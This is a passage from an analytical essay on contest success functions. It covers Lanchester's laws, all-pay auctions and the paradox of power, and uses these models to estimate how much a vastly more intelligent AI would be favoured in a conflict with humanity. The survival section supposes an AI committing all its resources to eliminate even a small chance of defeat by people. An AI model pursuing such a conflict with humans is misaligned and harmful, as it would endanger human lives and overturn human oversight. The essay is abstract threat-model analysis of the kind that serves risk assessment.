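dA/dt = −bAB  and  dB/dt = −aAB

Now aA − bB stays constant, and Alan wins if aA is larger than bB. An army of 1,000 that fights 500 equally effective soldiers ends with 500 survivors, and an army outnumbered three to one needs soldiers only a little more than three times as effective to win. The linear law also holds when the battle consists of one-to-one duels.

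These equations include no element of chance, which is why Hirshleifer compares them to infinite decisiveness. Hwang objects to that comparison and suggests calculating the winning probabilities from a version of the equations that includes chance.

Small armies show how much difference this makes. Suppose that all soldiers are equally effective, that chance decides who falls next, and that Alan has two soldiers to Bob's one. Under the square law, Bob's soldier is twice as likely to fall first, because two people are shooting at him. To win, he must survive that exchange, with a chance of one in three, and then win an even duel, so his overall chance is one in six. Under the linear law, the next casualty is equally likely to come from either side, and Bob's chance is one in four. The same calculation for larger armies gives:

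| Alan against Bob | Bob's chance, linear law | Bob's chance, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 20 against 10 | 3% | 1 in 1,500 |

Alan has a two-to-one advantage in both rows, but luck matters much less when the armies are larger. To match the square-law results with the ratio form, m would have to rise from 2.3 in the first row to 10.5 in the second. No fixed value of m can describe this random process, because it doesn't satisfy scale invariance. Hirshleifer's limit is a good approximation for large armies of clearly unequal strength, but Hwang's objection matters when armies are small or closely matched.

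Real battles may be less decisive than either law implies. According to the lecture notes, Joshua Epstein criticised Lanchester's model because its armies never retreat and crowding never stops a larger army from using all its soldiers. The notes also quote Lepingwell, who wrote in 1987 that there was little historical evidence for using the equations, although Hwang cites two studies that checked them against the battle of Iwo Jima and found support.

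### When strength depends on the opponent

No formula that gives each contestant a single strength can describe a contest like rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Alan has cavalry, Bob has archers and Carol has pikemen. Alan beats Bob at odds of 3 to 1, Bob beats Carol at 3 to 1, and Carol beats Alan at 3 to 1. If the odds equal the ratio of strengths, Alan is three times as strong as Bob, and Bob is three times as strong as Carol. Alan should then be a 9 to 1 favourite against Carol, but he loses to her three times in four.

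The independence axiom fails because Carol's presence changes Alan's odds against Bob. If all three fight at once and each has a one in three chance, Alan and Bob are equally likely to win. Without Carol, Alan is three times as likely to win as Bob.

Cycles can also arise from luck alone. Suppose Alan's performance is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, Bob's to be 1, 6 or 8, and Carol's to be 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but Alan beats Bob, Bob beats Carol and Carol beats Alan, each five times in nine. The derivations of the logistic and ratio forms avoid such cycles by assuming that the noise has the same shape for every side.

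We can still rank near equals below a champion who beats each of them 99 times in 100, even if their results against each other form a cycle. But if the independence axiom fails, we can't work out how Alan would do against Carol from his record against Bob and Bob's record against her. Multiplying the odds could greatly overstate or understate Alan's chances, even if we knew both odds exactly.

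## Where does intelligence enter the formula?

None of the formulas so far has a term for intelligence. A count of soldiers can go straight into a formula, but someone who calls a machine a thousand times as intelligent as its opponents still has to decide which part of the formula changes. Intelligence could multiply the effect of a side's other inputs, be one of several ingredients of its strength, make its own performance more consistent, or reduce the role of luck for everyone. With equal resources and m = 1, a thousandfold advantage gives a 99.9% chance of winning if intelligence is a multiplier, about 89% if it is an ingredient with a weight of 0.3, and 50% if it only reduces the role of luck.

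### A multiplier on other inputs

In the simplest case, a smarter side gets more out of the same resources. If one unit of Alan's input does as much as a units of Bob's, then a is Alan's effectiveness multiplier, and the ratio form becomes:

Alan's odds = (a × x / y)^m = a^m × (x / y)^m

The multiplier raises Alan's odds by a factor of a^m, whatever resources the two sides have. Being ten times as effective as Bob therefore improves Alan's odds as much as having ten times Bob's resources.

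An army's multiplier can be smaller than its soldiers' individual advantage. Under Lanchester's square law, soldiers who are nine times as deadly give their army a multiplier of only 3.

Jia and Skaperdas describe a common alternative, which Clark and Riis derived in 1998, that puts the multiplier outside the power, as c × x^m. The multiplier c equals a^m and is Alan's odds when inputs are equal. If c is 10, Alan is 100 times as effective when m is 0.5, but only 3.2 times as effective when m is 2.

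Rai and Sarin show how ability can become a multiplier of this kind. They treat an athlete's talent as one more input, which the athlete can't change during the contest. If strength is talent raised to one power times effort raised to another, the talent term is a constant that multiplies the effort term.

In the difference form, a multiplier is worth more to a side with more resources. With k at 0.04 and a multiplier of 1.5, Alan wins 55% of the time when both sides have 10 units and 88% of the time when both have 100.

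The multiplier may also have an upper limit. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with such a limit. Once a side makes nearly the best possible use of its resources, more intelligence can't help it much, though it could still gain from speed or memory. Nobody knows how far humans are from that limit in a war.

### One factor of production among several

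Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, and asking how much an extra unit adds when other inputs are scarce. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes.

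Economists often model such combinations with a Cobb-Douglas function. If I is a side's intelligence, R is its material resources, and b is a weight between 0 and 1, then:

Capacity = I^b × R^(1−b)

If we use capacity as the input in the ratio form, we get:

Alan's odds = (ratio of intelligence)^(m × b) × (ratio of resources)^(m × (1−b))

The two exponents add up to m, so a lower weight on intelligence means a higher weight on resources. With m at 1, b at 0.3 and equal resources, a thousandfold advantage in intelligence gives odds of 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9 to 1, which is an 89% chance of winning. The next table shows how the result depends on b.

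| Weight on intelligence, b | 10 times as intelligent | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 89% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 91% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

If b is 0.3, a side needs to be about 4.5 million times as intelligent as its opponent to have a 99% chance of winning. High decisiveness can make up for a low weight, because the effect of intelligence depends on m times b. If m is 2 and b is 0.3, a thousandfold advantage in intelligence gives a 98% chance.

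These numbers also depend on how we measure intelligence. We could measure it by computing power, but a thousand times the computing power may not produce a thousand times the useful thinking. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) allow for this with another exponent, which they set at 0.94 using an estimate of returns to scale in professional services. That would lower the 89% to 88%, but an exponent of 0.5 would lower it to 74%.

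### When resources are a bottleneck

The Cobb-Douglas function doesn't really capture Amodei's point about planes. With b at 0.3, every tenfold increase in intelligence doubles capacity, however few planes there are. A more general function has an extra parameter, s, for how easily one ingredient can replace the other:

Capacity = (b × I^s + (1−b) × R^s)^(1/s)

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 / (1 − s). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. Below 1, the scarcer ingredient limits capacity, and above 1, a side can make up for a lack of one ingredient with enough of the other. Here are Alan's chances with equal resources, m at 1 and b at 0.3:

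| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as intelligent | 1,000 times | Infinitely intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 63% | 63% |
| 1 | 67% | 89% | 100% |
| 2 | 73% | 99% | 100% |

In the top row, Alan's capacity can't exceed 1.7 times Bob's unless he gets more resources. This limits his chance of winning to 63%, or to 89% if m were 4.

Kording and Marinescu use a function of this kind for the whole economy. They think of intelligence as a way to make better use of things that act on the physical world, such as arms or excavators, so its benefits run out once those things work at their physical limits. They borrowed their elasticity of 0.6 from an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, because nobody has measured the one they need. As evidence of saturation, they note, for example, that information technology never added more than about one percentage point to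 annual economic growth. This is some reason to expect bottlenecks in an economy, but a war might have different ones.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar mathematics to scientific research, with an elasticity of 0.5. If machines account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do everything else. But if AI also took over 90% of the tasks people do now, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. The range of tasks AI can do may therefore matter more than how well it does them.

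Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work in them is thinking, and to speed up drug development or particle physics much less. By the same reasoning, intelligence could have a weight close to 1 in a conflict over computer networks and a much lower weight in one that depended on factories and soldiers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a more optimistic view of how far thinking can relieve bottlenecks. It argues that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful ones and analysing their results. It adds that simulations could replace some experiments, and that there would be strong incentives to build more physical capital. The paper is about research, but the argument also applies to conflict, where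 a very intelligent side might acquire resources it didn't have at the start. The weight on intelligence could then be low in a week-long war and much higher in a ten-year struggle.

### Less noise in a side's own performance

A smarter side might make fewer blunders without doing any better on a good day. This would make its performance more consistent and raise its average, which is a gain in input. We can isolate the effect of consistency by holding the average fixed.

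Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, works out the mathematics for team sports. When luck is normally distributed, Alan's chance of winning depends on this ratio:

Alan's average lead / √(variance of Alan's performance + variance of Bob's)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and Alan's average lead is also 1. The ratio is 1 / √2, or 0.71, and Alan wins 76% of the time. If he becomes perfectly consistent, the ratio rises to 1 and his chance of winning to 84%. Alan can't raise it further without a larger lead, because Bob's performance still varies and will sometimes beat his.

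When both sides have equal noise, eliminating the leader's own noise raises his chance of winning as much as a 41% larger lead would. The chance of losing falls by a larger proportion for a strong favourite. Alan's falls from 24% to 16% if he leads by one standard deviation, and from 1.7% to 0.13% if he leads by three.

If Alan is behind, however, consistency hurts him, because he needs good luck to catch up. When he trails by one standard deviation, eliminating his own noise lowers his chance of winning from 24% to 16%. An intelligent underdog would do better to gamble. Skinner gives the example of a basketball team that scores on 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against an opponent that scores on 55% of its two-point shots. Switching to three-point shots lowers the team's expected score by a tenth but raises the variance by 90%. With 20 possessions left, the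 switch is worthwhile if the team is more than about eight points behind.

Bob can use the same tactic against a perfectly consistent Alan. If Alan leads by 1 and Bob doubles the standard deviation of his own performance without lowering its average, Alan's chance of winning drops from 84% to 69%, which is lower than it was before he became consistent.

### Higher decisiveness for the whole contest

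Intelligence could also raise m, the decisiveness of the contest. If Alan has three times Bob's input, an increase in m from 1 to 2 raises his chance of winning from 75% to 90%. A higher m always helps the side with more input and has no effect when the sides are equal. An AI with fewer effective resources than humanity would therefore reduce its chances by raising m.

One way to reduce the role of luck is to plan for a long campaign instead of a single battle. Skinner points out that a basketball underdog wants a short game, because luck averages out over a long one. Suppose one team scores two points on 55% of its possessions and the other on 50%. The normal approximation gives the better team a 64% chance of winning if each side has 25 possessions, 76% with 100 and 92% with 400. Eliminating his own noise helps Alan only to a limited extent, but a long enough contest averages out Bob's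 luck too, so Alan's chance of winning approaches certainty.

One side alone may not be able to choose the decisiveness of a war. In *Parametric Contest Success Functions*, Rai and Sarin (2007) distinguish individual contestants' traits from a noise parameter that all contestants share. They think the shared parameter best suits contests with an administrator who sets the rules and announces them in advance. A war has no administrator, and if the stronger side tries to avoid risky battles, the weaker side has good reason to force them.

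Intelligence can also affect the inputs in two ways. If it halves the cost of effort, a side can buy twice the input with the same budget, although it may choose to spend less. If it lets a side make more attempts at the same task, the additional attempts count as extra input as long as the attempts are independent and only the best one matters.

### Telling the channels apart

The table below compares three of these channels. In the multiplier and decisiveness rows, "ahead" means having three times the opponent's resources. In the noise row, it means having a lead of one standard deviation. "Behind" means the reverse.

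| What intelligence does | Ahead | Level | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the side three times as effective (m = 1) | 75% → 90% | 50% → 75% | 25% → 50% |
| Removes the side's own noise | 76% → 84% | 50% → 50% | 24% → 16% |
| Raises decisiveness from 1 to 2 | 75% → 90% | 50% → 50% | 25% → 10% |

To claim that intelligence wins wars, we therefore need to specify how it enters the formula. If intelligence reduces the role of luck, an AI benefits only if it is already ahead, and we would need to argue separately that it will be. If intelligence is a multiplier, we need to know how large the multiplier is. If it is one ingredient among several, we need to know how much weight it has and whether the others could limit its effect.

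Stockfish's record against humans doesn't establish where intelligence enters the formula. Chess gives both players the same pieces, so the record shows how skill affects the odds when resources are equal, but not how much skill would compensate for a lack of resources. The comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of industrial production. A modern army has better knowledge than the regiment, but also nearly two centuries of additional production behind it.

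When the smarter side is already ahead, a multiplier and higher decisiveness can both raise its chance of winning from 75% to 90%. To tell them apart, we would need to repeat the contest with the same difference in intelligence but different resources. A multiplier improves the smarter side's odds by the same factor every time, while higher decisiveness helps that side when it has more resources and hurts it when it has fewer. Reducing the noise in the smarter side's own performance has the same pattern of effects as higher decisiveness, so we would also have to watch each side perform the same task many times without an opponent and measure how much its results vary.

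We could estimate b by varying intelligence and resources separately. The odds would respond to intelligence with exponent m × b and to resources with exponent m × (1 − b), so measuring both exponents would give us m and b. If each further tenfold increase in intelligence improved the odds by less than the one before, that would suggest a bottleneck.

Military analysts have tried something similar with skill and technology. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, studied the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led Coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. He reran a computer reconstruction of one tank battle, changing one factor at a time. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle reported that American losses were about ten times as high when the Americans had less advanced technology but the Iraqis made the same mistakes. He concluded that the low losses required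 both new technology and a large gap in skill, because Iraqi errors created the openings that the technology let Coalition forces exploit.

Multiplication alone could explain part of this. If skill and technology each reduced losses tenfold, an army would need both to reduce them a hundredfold. But Biddle's theory also implies that technology helps much less against a skilled defender, whereas a fixed multiplier would reduce losses by the same factor against any defender. An AI's multiplier might likewise depend on how many mistakes its opponents made.

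Another analyst, Daryl Press, argued that either advantage would have been enough for a one-sided victory. Biddle answered that he was explaining the size of the losses, since few people had doubted the Coalition would win. His experiments are therefore more informative about the winner's losses than about the probability of victory.

If most contests are close, even a large set of results may not show how often pure chance decides the outcome. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, study a model in which pure chance decides some fraction of contests and the rest follow a logistic curve. If that fraction is 20%, even an infinitely good player loses one contest in ten. Greater intelligence could make the curve steeper without changing this limit. Jerdee and Newman found that the steepness of the curve and the fraction decided by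 chance are hard to separate when opponents are evenly matched, because a flatter curve and more pure chance both produce more upsets.

For example, suppose one contest has no pure chance and a k of 1, while a second has 20% pure chance and a k of 1.25. A player with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time in both, but a player with a lead of 5 wins 99% of the time in the first and 90% in the second.

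## What happens when each side chooses how hard to fight?

A more capable side may use only part of its capability, because fighting consumes resources and a weak opponent doesn't justify a large effort. The weaker side may give up or commit everything it has. When both sides weigh the resources they would consume, the weaker side can have a several percent chance of winning, even against an advantage that would otherwise make its defeat almost certain.

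### Equal prizes and unequal ability

Suppose that Alan and Bob again compete for a $100 prize under the ratio form, and that Alan's effectiveness multiplier is a, so each dollar he spends does as much as a of Bob's dollars. Let x be Alan's spending, V the value of the prize and p Alan's chance of winning. An extra dollar from Alan raises p by m × p × (1 − p) / x. He should keep spending until that dollar brings him one more dollar of prize on average:

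V × m × p × (1 − p) / x = 1, so x = m × p × (1 − p) × V

Bob's calculation leads to the same amount, so the two sides spend equally, however unequal their abilities. Alan's odds are then a^m, which gives:

Each side's spending = V × m × a^m / (1 + a^m)²

Here are the results when m is 1 and the prize is $100:

| Alan's multiplier a | Each side spends | Alan's chance | Alan's average profit | Bob's average profit |
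|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 50% | $25 | $25 |
| 10 | $8.26 | 91% | $83 | 83 cents |
| 100 | 98 cents | 99% | $98 | 1 cent |

Economists call this fall in spending the discouragement effect. When one side is very likely to win, an extra dollar from either side hardly changes the outcome. The name fits Bob better than Alan, who spends less because he doesn't need to spend more. In an abandoned paper on rivalry, the economist Rasmusen derived the same pattern, in which both players make equal efforts and try harder when they are evenly matched. He also found that if the contest lasts several periods, the player who is ahead makes the greater effort in every period except the last.

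Alan's odds stay at a^m because he and Bob cut their spending by the same amount. With a multiplier of 10, Alan would win only 91% of the time even if he were a thousand times as rich as Bob, as long as Bob could afford to spend $8.26.

How much each side wants to win does affect the odds. If the prize is worth more to one of them, that side spends proportionally more, and Alan's odds become:

(a × Alan's prize / Bob's prize)^m

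An opponent's tenfold advantage in ability therefore disappears if Bob values victory ten times as much and has the money to spend accordingly.

### When decisiveness is high

This equilibrium breaks down when m is too large. Suppose m is 2 and Alan is ten times as effective. The formula tells each side to spend $1.96. Bob would then win about 1% of the time, which is worth 99 cents to him, so he would lose 97 cents on average and do better to stay out. In general, Bob's average profit is V × (1 − p) × (1 − m × p). It becomes negative when m exceeds 1 / p, which is the same as:

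m > 1 + a^(−m)

The limit on m is 2 when the sides are equally able. It falls to about 1.08 when Alan is ten times as effective and to 1.01 when he is a hundred times as effective.

Bob can't stay out every time. If Alan expected no opposition, he would spend a cent, and Bob could then beat him cheaply. So at least one side has to be unpredictable. With m at 2 and a at 10, there is an equilibrium in which Alan always spends $5, while Bob chooses at random, spending nothing with 90% probability and $50 with 10% probability. When Bob fights, his $50 matches Alan's $5, so each has an even chance of winning. Overall, Alan wins 95% of the time.

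Even in the all-pay auction, where m is infinite, Alan wins only 95% of the time with a tenfold advantage. Bob will never spend more than the $100 he could win, so Alan never needs to spend more than $10. In equilibrium, Alan spends a random amount between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. Bob spends nothing 90% of the time, and otherwise spends a random amount between $0 and $100, again with every amount equally likely.

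To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob spends $40. He wins if Alan has spent less than $4, which happens 40% of the time, so his average winnings are $40 and his average profit is zero. Any other amount up to $100 also gives him zero. If Alan spends $4, he wins whenever Bob stays out or spends less than $40, which is 94% of the time, so his average profit is $90. Any other amount up to $10 gives him the same profit. Bob fights one time in ten and wins half of those fights, so he wins 5% of all contests. For any multiplier a of 1 or more, Bob's chance of winning is 1 / (2a).

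Alan could guarantee victory by spending $10, but if he always did, Bob would give up and Alan would be wasting most of the money. Once Alan cut his spending, Bob would have a reason to fight again. Luck plays no part in the fighting itself, so Bob's 5% chance of winning comes from Alan's wish to save money.

The next table shows how Alan's chance depends on m when he is ten times as effective as Bob.

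| Decisiveness m | Both spend a fixed, equal amount | Both choose their spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 95% |
| 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Infinite | 100% | 95% |

So if both sides are trying to make a profit, high decisiveness helps the stronger side less than the formula alone suggests. Ewerhart proved that in the difference form, the sides' average profits approach those of the all-pay auction as noise disappears. In this example, those profits are $90 for Alan and nothing for Bob. Ewerhart and Sun showed in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that with more than two contestants, at least two keep bidding as the contest becomes more decisive, and the rest eventually drop out.

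### Peace and submission

In the ratio form, the two sides can never both stay unarmed in equilibrium. If neither spends anything, either side could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% by spending a single cent. Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw, because peace does sometimes occur.

In his difference form, a small amount of spending buys only a small advantage. With k at 0.04, the first dollar raises Alan's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the prize is $100, that increase is worth $1, which is what it cost. Later dollars are worth less, so neither side gains by arming, and each expects $50. Peace is an equilibrium as long as neither side's prize is worth more than 4 / k.

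One side may also submit. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth $400 to Alan and $100 to Bob, with k still at 0.04. Alan spends $65.85 and wins 93.3% of the time. Bob spends nothing and keeps a 6.7% chance, worth $6.70. Spending would not make Bob better off, because each dollar would raise his chance by at most one percentage point, which is worth at most $1 to him. Alan stops at $65.85 because another dollar would raise his chance by less than a quarter of a point, which is worth less than $1 even with a $400 prize.

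Ewerhart shows that an advantage in ability has the same effect on the odds as a more valuable prize. If both prizes are worth $100 but Alan is four times as effective, Bob again submits and keeps his 6.7%, though the victory now costs Alan only $16.46. Ewerhart also proved that the difference form always has exactly one equilibrium, and found two kinds that Hirshleifer had left for later work:

- In an insurgency, the stronger side always deploys the same force. The weaker side usually does nothing, but occasionally attacks with a larger force. If the prize becomes more valuable to the stronger side, attacks become rarer but no smaller.
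- In a war, both sides choose their forces at random.

Peace is least likely in this model when the prize is large, and more noise can turn war into peace. Real-world peace isn't strong evidence for the difference form, because countries may also refrain from fighting when they fear destruction or can reach a bargain.

We compare Bob's chances in three models where both sides choose their spending. The prize is worth $100 to each side, and k is 0.04 in the difference form.

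| Model | Alan 10 times as effective | Alan 100 times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form (m = 1) | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 |
| All-pay auction | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Difference form | 1 in 39 | 1 in 399 |

In each row, Bob's chance falls about tenfold when Alan's advantage grows tenfold. With fixed inputs, the same difference form gave a side with 100 units a one in four quadrillion chance against a side with 1,000. The result here is so different because Alan stops adding to his lead once the extra safety would cost more than it is worth to him. A weaker opponent's chance then depends heavily on how much the stronger side is willing to pay to remove it.

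### When inequality makes a fight harder

Hirshleifer's formula gives an exception to the discouragement effect. With prizes of $100 and k at 0.04, equally able sides spend nothing. If Alan becomes four times as effective, conquest becomes worth paying for and he spends $16.46. A larger advantage makes conquest less expensive, so his spending falls to $9.09 when he is ten times as effective and to $1.50 when he is a hundred times as effective, but it never returns to zero.

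Another exception arises when the winner gains an advantage in later fights. Mehlum and Moene (2016), in *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry*, studied struggles between an incumbent and a challenger who can change places. They found that the conditions that keep a regime stable can also make the conflict hard-fought.

For example, suppose Alan and Bob compete for $100 in every round, m is 1, and each future round counts for 10% less than the one before it. If they are always equally able, each spends $25 a round. Suppose instead that whoever won the last round is ten times as effective in the next. If there were only one round, this advantage would reduce each side's spending to $8.26. But when the rounds repeat, the winner gets both the $100 and the advantage in the next round, which makes winning worth about $379. Each side therefore spends about $31, more than if they were equal.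 The incumbent still wins 91% of the rounds, so the regime looks secure even though both sides are fighting hard to control it.

### The paradox of power

So far, each side has paid for its effort with money its opponent couldn't take. But in many conflicts, the richer side's wealth is part of the prize. Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1991 that this gives the poorer side a reason to fight proportionally harder, and called the result the paradox of power.

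Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a simple version. Each side divides its resources between weapons and useful production. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the winner takes all of it. Under the ratio form, if neither side is too poor, both choose the same amount of weapons:

Weapons = m / (m + 1) × the average of the two sides' resources

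Suppose Alan has 200 units of resources, Bob has 100, and m is 1. Each spends 75 on weapons, which is 37.5% of Alan's resources and 75% of Bob's. They produce 150 between them, and each has an even chance of taking it. Their average incomes are equal, although Alan began with twice as much.

Both sides buy the same amount of weapons because they face the same trade-off. Whether Alan or Bob spends it, a unit spent on weapons takes one unit out of the common pool and raises the spender's chance of winning by the same amount. Alan's extra resources go into production, where Bob can capture them.

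Hirshleifer called complete equalisation the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, the gap only narrows, as when Bob is so poor that he puts everything into weapons and still can't match Alan. In this model, Bob puts everything into weapons when his resources are no more than m / (m + 2) of Alan's. The next table gives the results when Alan has 1,000 units and Bob has 100, all of which Bob spends on weapons.

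| Decisiveness m | Alan's weapons | Alan's chance | Ratio of average incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 235 | 85% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 215 | 91% | 9.9 to 1 |
| 4 | 198 | 94% | 15 to 1 |

Alan starts with ten times Bob's resources. Conflict narrows that gap when m is below about 3 and widens it when m is higher. This agrees with the general conclusion of *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) that the richer side gains in relative terms only if conflict is decisive enough.

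A related pattern appears when people stake resources directly on a fight. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer simulation in which the winner takes what the loser has staked. It calls fights with m below 1 "poor-rewarding" and the others "rich-rewarding". If Alan stakes $3 against Bob's $1, he loses 46 cents on average when m is 0.5, breaks even when m is 1, and gains 60 cents when m is 2.

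The model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas also shows that being better at peaceful work can be a disadvantage. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources and m is 1. Alan is four times as productive as Bob, but no better at making or using weapons. Alan gives up more than Bob by arming, because each unit he puts into weapons could have produced four units of goods. He puts 42 units into weapons, Bob puts in 83, and Alan wins only one time in three. If Alan were four times as good at both production and fighting, this would be equivalent to having four times Bob's resources, and he would win 55% of the time. A general claim that a side is more productive therefore doesn't establish that it would win a fight.

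The paradox depends on the winner being able to take everything. If Alan could protect his factories, Bob would have less to gain from fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also warn that incomes may not become fully equal when the two sides' work is complementary, as it might be between trading partners.

### Do people behave like this?

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the theory in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people. Participants divided their resources between production and conflict. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners at random each round.

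The participants' choices were much closer to the equilibrium than to the cooperative solution, which gives the pair the largest total income. The results also supported the paradox of power.

People did cooperate somewhat more than the equilibrium predicts, especially when they kept the same partner. By the sixteenth round, their choices were further from the equilibrium than they had been over the experiment as a whole. If one partner departed from it, the other tended to do the same. Durham and colleagues suggest that people who meet repeatedly learn to cooperate. If so, the equilibrium would be a better guide to a single conflict between strangers than to a long rivalry, where both sides can learn restraint.

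In a later experiment, *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) gave people a choice between production and protection, and let them bargain before any winner-take-all fight. They varied the participants' starting resources and the contest success function. Most people spent too much preparing for a fight, but many then compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. Heavy spending on weapons may therefore be a poor sign that someone intends to fight.

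These results support the reasoning behind the models better than they support the exact odds. The participants played for modest sums of money, and the experimenters supplied the contest success function. Real opponents would have to guess how decisive their conflict was before deciding how hard to fight.

### Fights for survival

When Alan accepts a 5% chance of defeat to save a few dollars, he assumes he would survive losing. In a fight for survival, the losing side gets nothing from the money it saved. This affects the weaker side much more than the stronger one, because the weaker side is less likely to survive to use its savings.

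Suppose Alan and Bob have equal budgets, m is 1, and Alan is 100 times as effective. Both value survival at the same multiple of their budgets, and each can enjoy unspent money only if he survives. Bob spends everything if that multiple is more than about 1.07. Alan spends everything only if the multiple is more than 101, because he expects to win and keep whatever he hasn't spent.

If both value survival at ten times their budgets, Bob commits everything and Alan commits only 32% of what he has. Bob's chance is then 3%, compared with 1% if Alan had also spent everything. At higher stakes, Alan spends more and this extra chance shrinks. Once survival is worth more than 101 budgets to both of them, neither holds anything back, and the odds are the same as for fixed inputs:

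Alan's odds = (a × Alan's budget / Bob's budget)^m

Decisiveness then has its full effect again. A side that is ten times as effective as an opponent with the same budget wins 99% of the time when m is 2, compared with 95% when both sides fight for profit. In the all-pay auction it wins every time. In the production example, Alan's tenfold advantage in resources gave him a 70% chance of winning when m was 1 and a 94% chance when m was 4. If he put all his resources into weapons, as his opponent does, his chances would rise to 91% and 99.99%.

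The odds in a conflict between humans and AI would therefore depend partly on what each side stood to lose. People facing extinction would have strong reason to commit everything they had, if they recognised the danger in time. A much stronger AI might commit less if it had other uses for its resources, which would somewhat improve the humans' odds. But it would commit everything if it cared enough about removing even a small chance of defeat.

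## How much does a defender's built-in advantage matter?

In the cases so far, one side has been stronger because it had more resources, used them better or committed more of them. A defender can also gain an advantage from its position. Troops behind cover are harder to hit than troops crossing open ground, and a company's security team already controls the machines a hacker wants to enter. How much this advantage offsets a large capability ratio depends on how it enters the formula and on how many places the defender has to hold.

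### A multiplier or a headstart

Suppose Alan attacks and Bob defends. The usual way to favour Bob is to multiply his term in the ratio form by a constant, d:

Alan's odds = (Alan's input / Bob's input)^m / d

Jia and Skaperdas suggest this for conflicts in which one party is defending, and cite Grossman and Kim (1995) as an example. They add that the defender usually, but not always, has the advantage. The constant is the same multiplier that Clark and Riis derived, except that here it comes from Bob's position instead of his skill.

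If d is 3, Bob wins three times in four against an equal force, whatever the decisiveness. The ratio Alan needs for an even chance is 3^(1/m), which varies a great deal:

| Decisiveness m | Alan's chance with equal inputs | Ratio Alan needs for an even chance | Ratio Alan needs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 9 | 729 |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.3 | 2.3 |

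When m is 4, Alan can cancel Bob's advantage with about a third more troops than Bob. If the multiplier applies to Bob's numbers instead of his odds, so that each defender is worth three attackers, Alan needs three times as many troops as Bob to cancel it, whatever the value of m.

The alternative is a headstart, a fixed amount h that we add to Bob's input, such as a fortress worth 200 soldiers. With m at 1:

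Alan's odds = Alan's input / (Bob's input + h)

If Bob has 100 soldiers and the fortress, Alan needs 300 for an even chance, just as he would against a threefold multiplier. The two kinds of advantage come apart when both armies grow:

| Alan against Bob (m = 1) | No advantage | Threefold multiplier | Headstart of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 against 100 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 3,000 against 1,000 | 75% | 50% | 71% |
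| 30,000 against 10,000 | 75% | 50% | 74.6% |

The headstart fades because 200 extra soldiers add little to an army of thousands. But it protects Bob even if he has no soldiers, whereas a threefold multiplier does not. In the difference form, a headstart has the same effect at any scale. Adding h to Bob's input multiplies his odds by e^(kh), so with k at 0.04, a headstart of about 27 units always triples them.

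Yu (2025) derives a formula with both an added term and a multiplier in *Contest success functions with luck*. Each side's strength is b + a × x^m, where x is its effort. Yu calls b "luck" because it gives a contestant some chance of winning without any effort. Skaperdas's scale invariance rules out this term because doubling everyone's effort can change the odds. For example, if a, b and m are all 1 and three contestants put in 2, 1 and 0, the first wins half the time, but doubling all the inputs raises that to five times in nine.

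Yu therefore uses a weaker axiom about how much contestants reduce each other's chances of winning. Suppose Alan's effort cuts Bob's chance by 20% of what it would otherwise be, and Bob's effort cuts Alan's by 10%. Alan's effect is twice Bob's, and the axiom requires that ratio to stay the same if everyone's inputs grow by the same factor. Under this axiom, only the part of strength that comes from effort has to follow a power law. Rai and Sarin note that adding a constant also lets the formula give sensible chances when nobody commits anything.

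The distinction also matters when the sides choose their spending. Suppose the prize is $100 and m is 1, so equal sides would spend $25 each. With a threefold multiplier, Bob wins 75% of the time. If he instead has a headstart worth $10, he spends $15 rather than $25 and still wins only half the time. A headstart improves his odds only if it is worth more than $25. Once it equals the $100 prize, Alan doesn't attack at all.

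### The three-to-one rule

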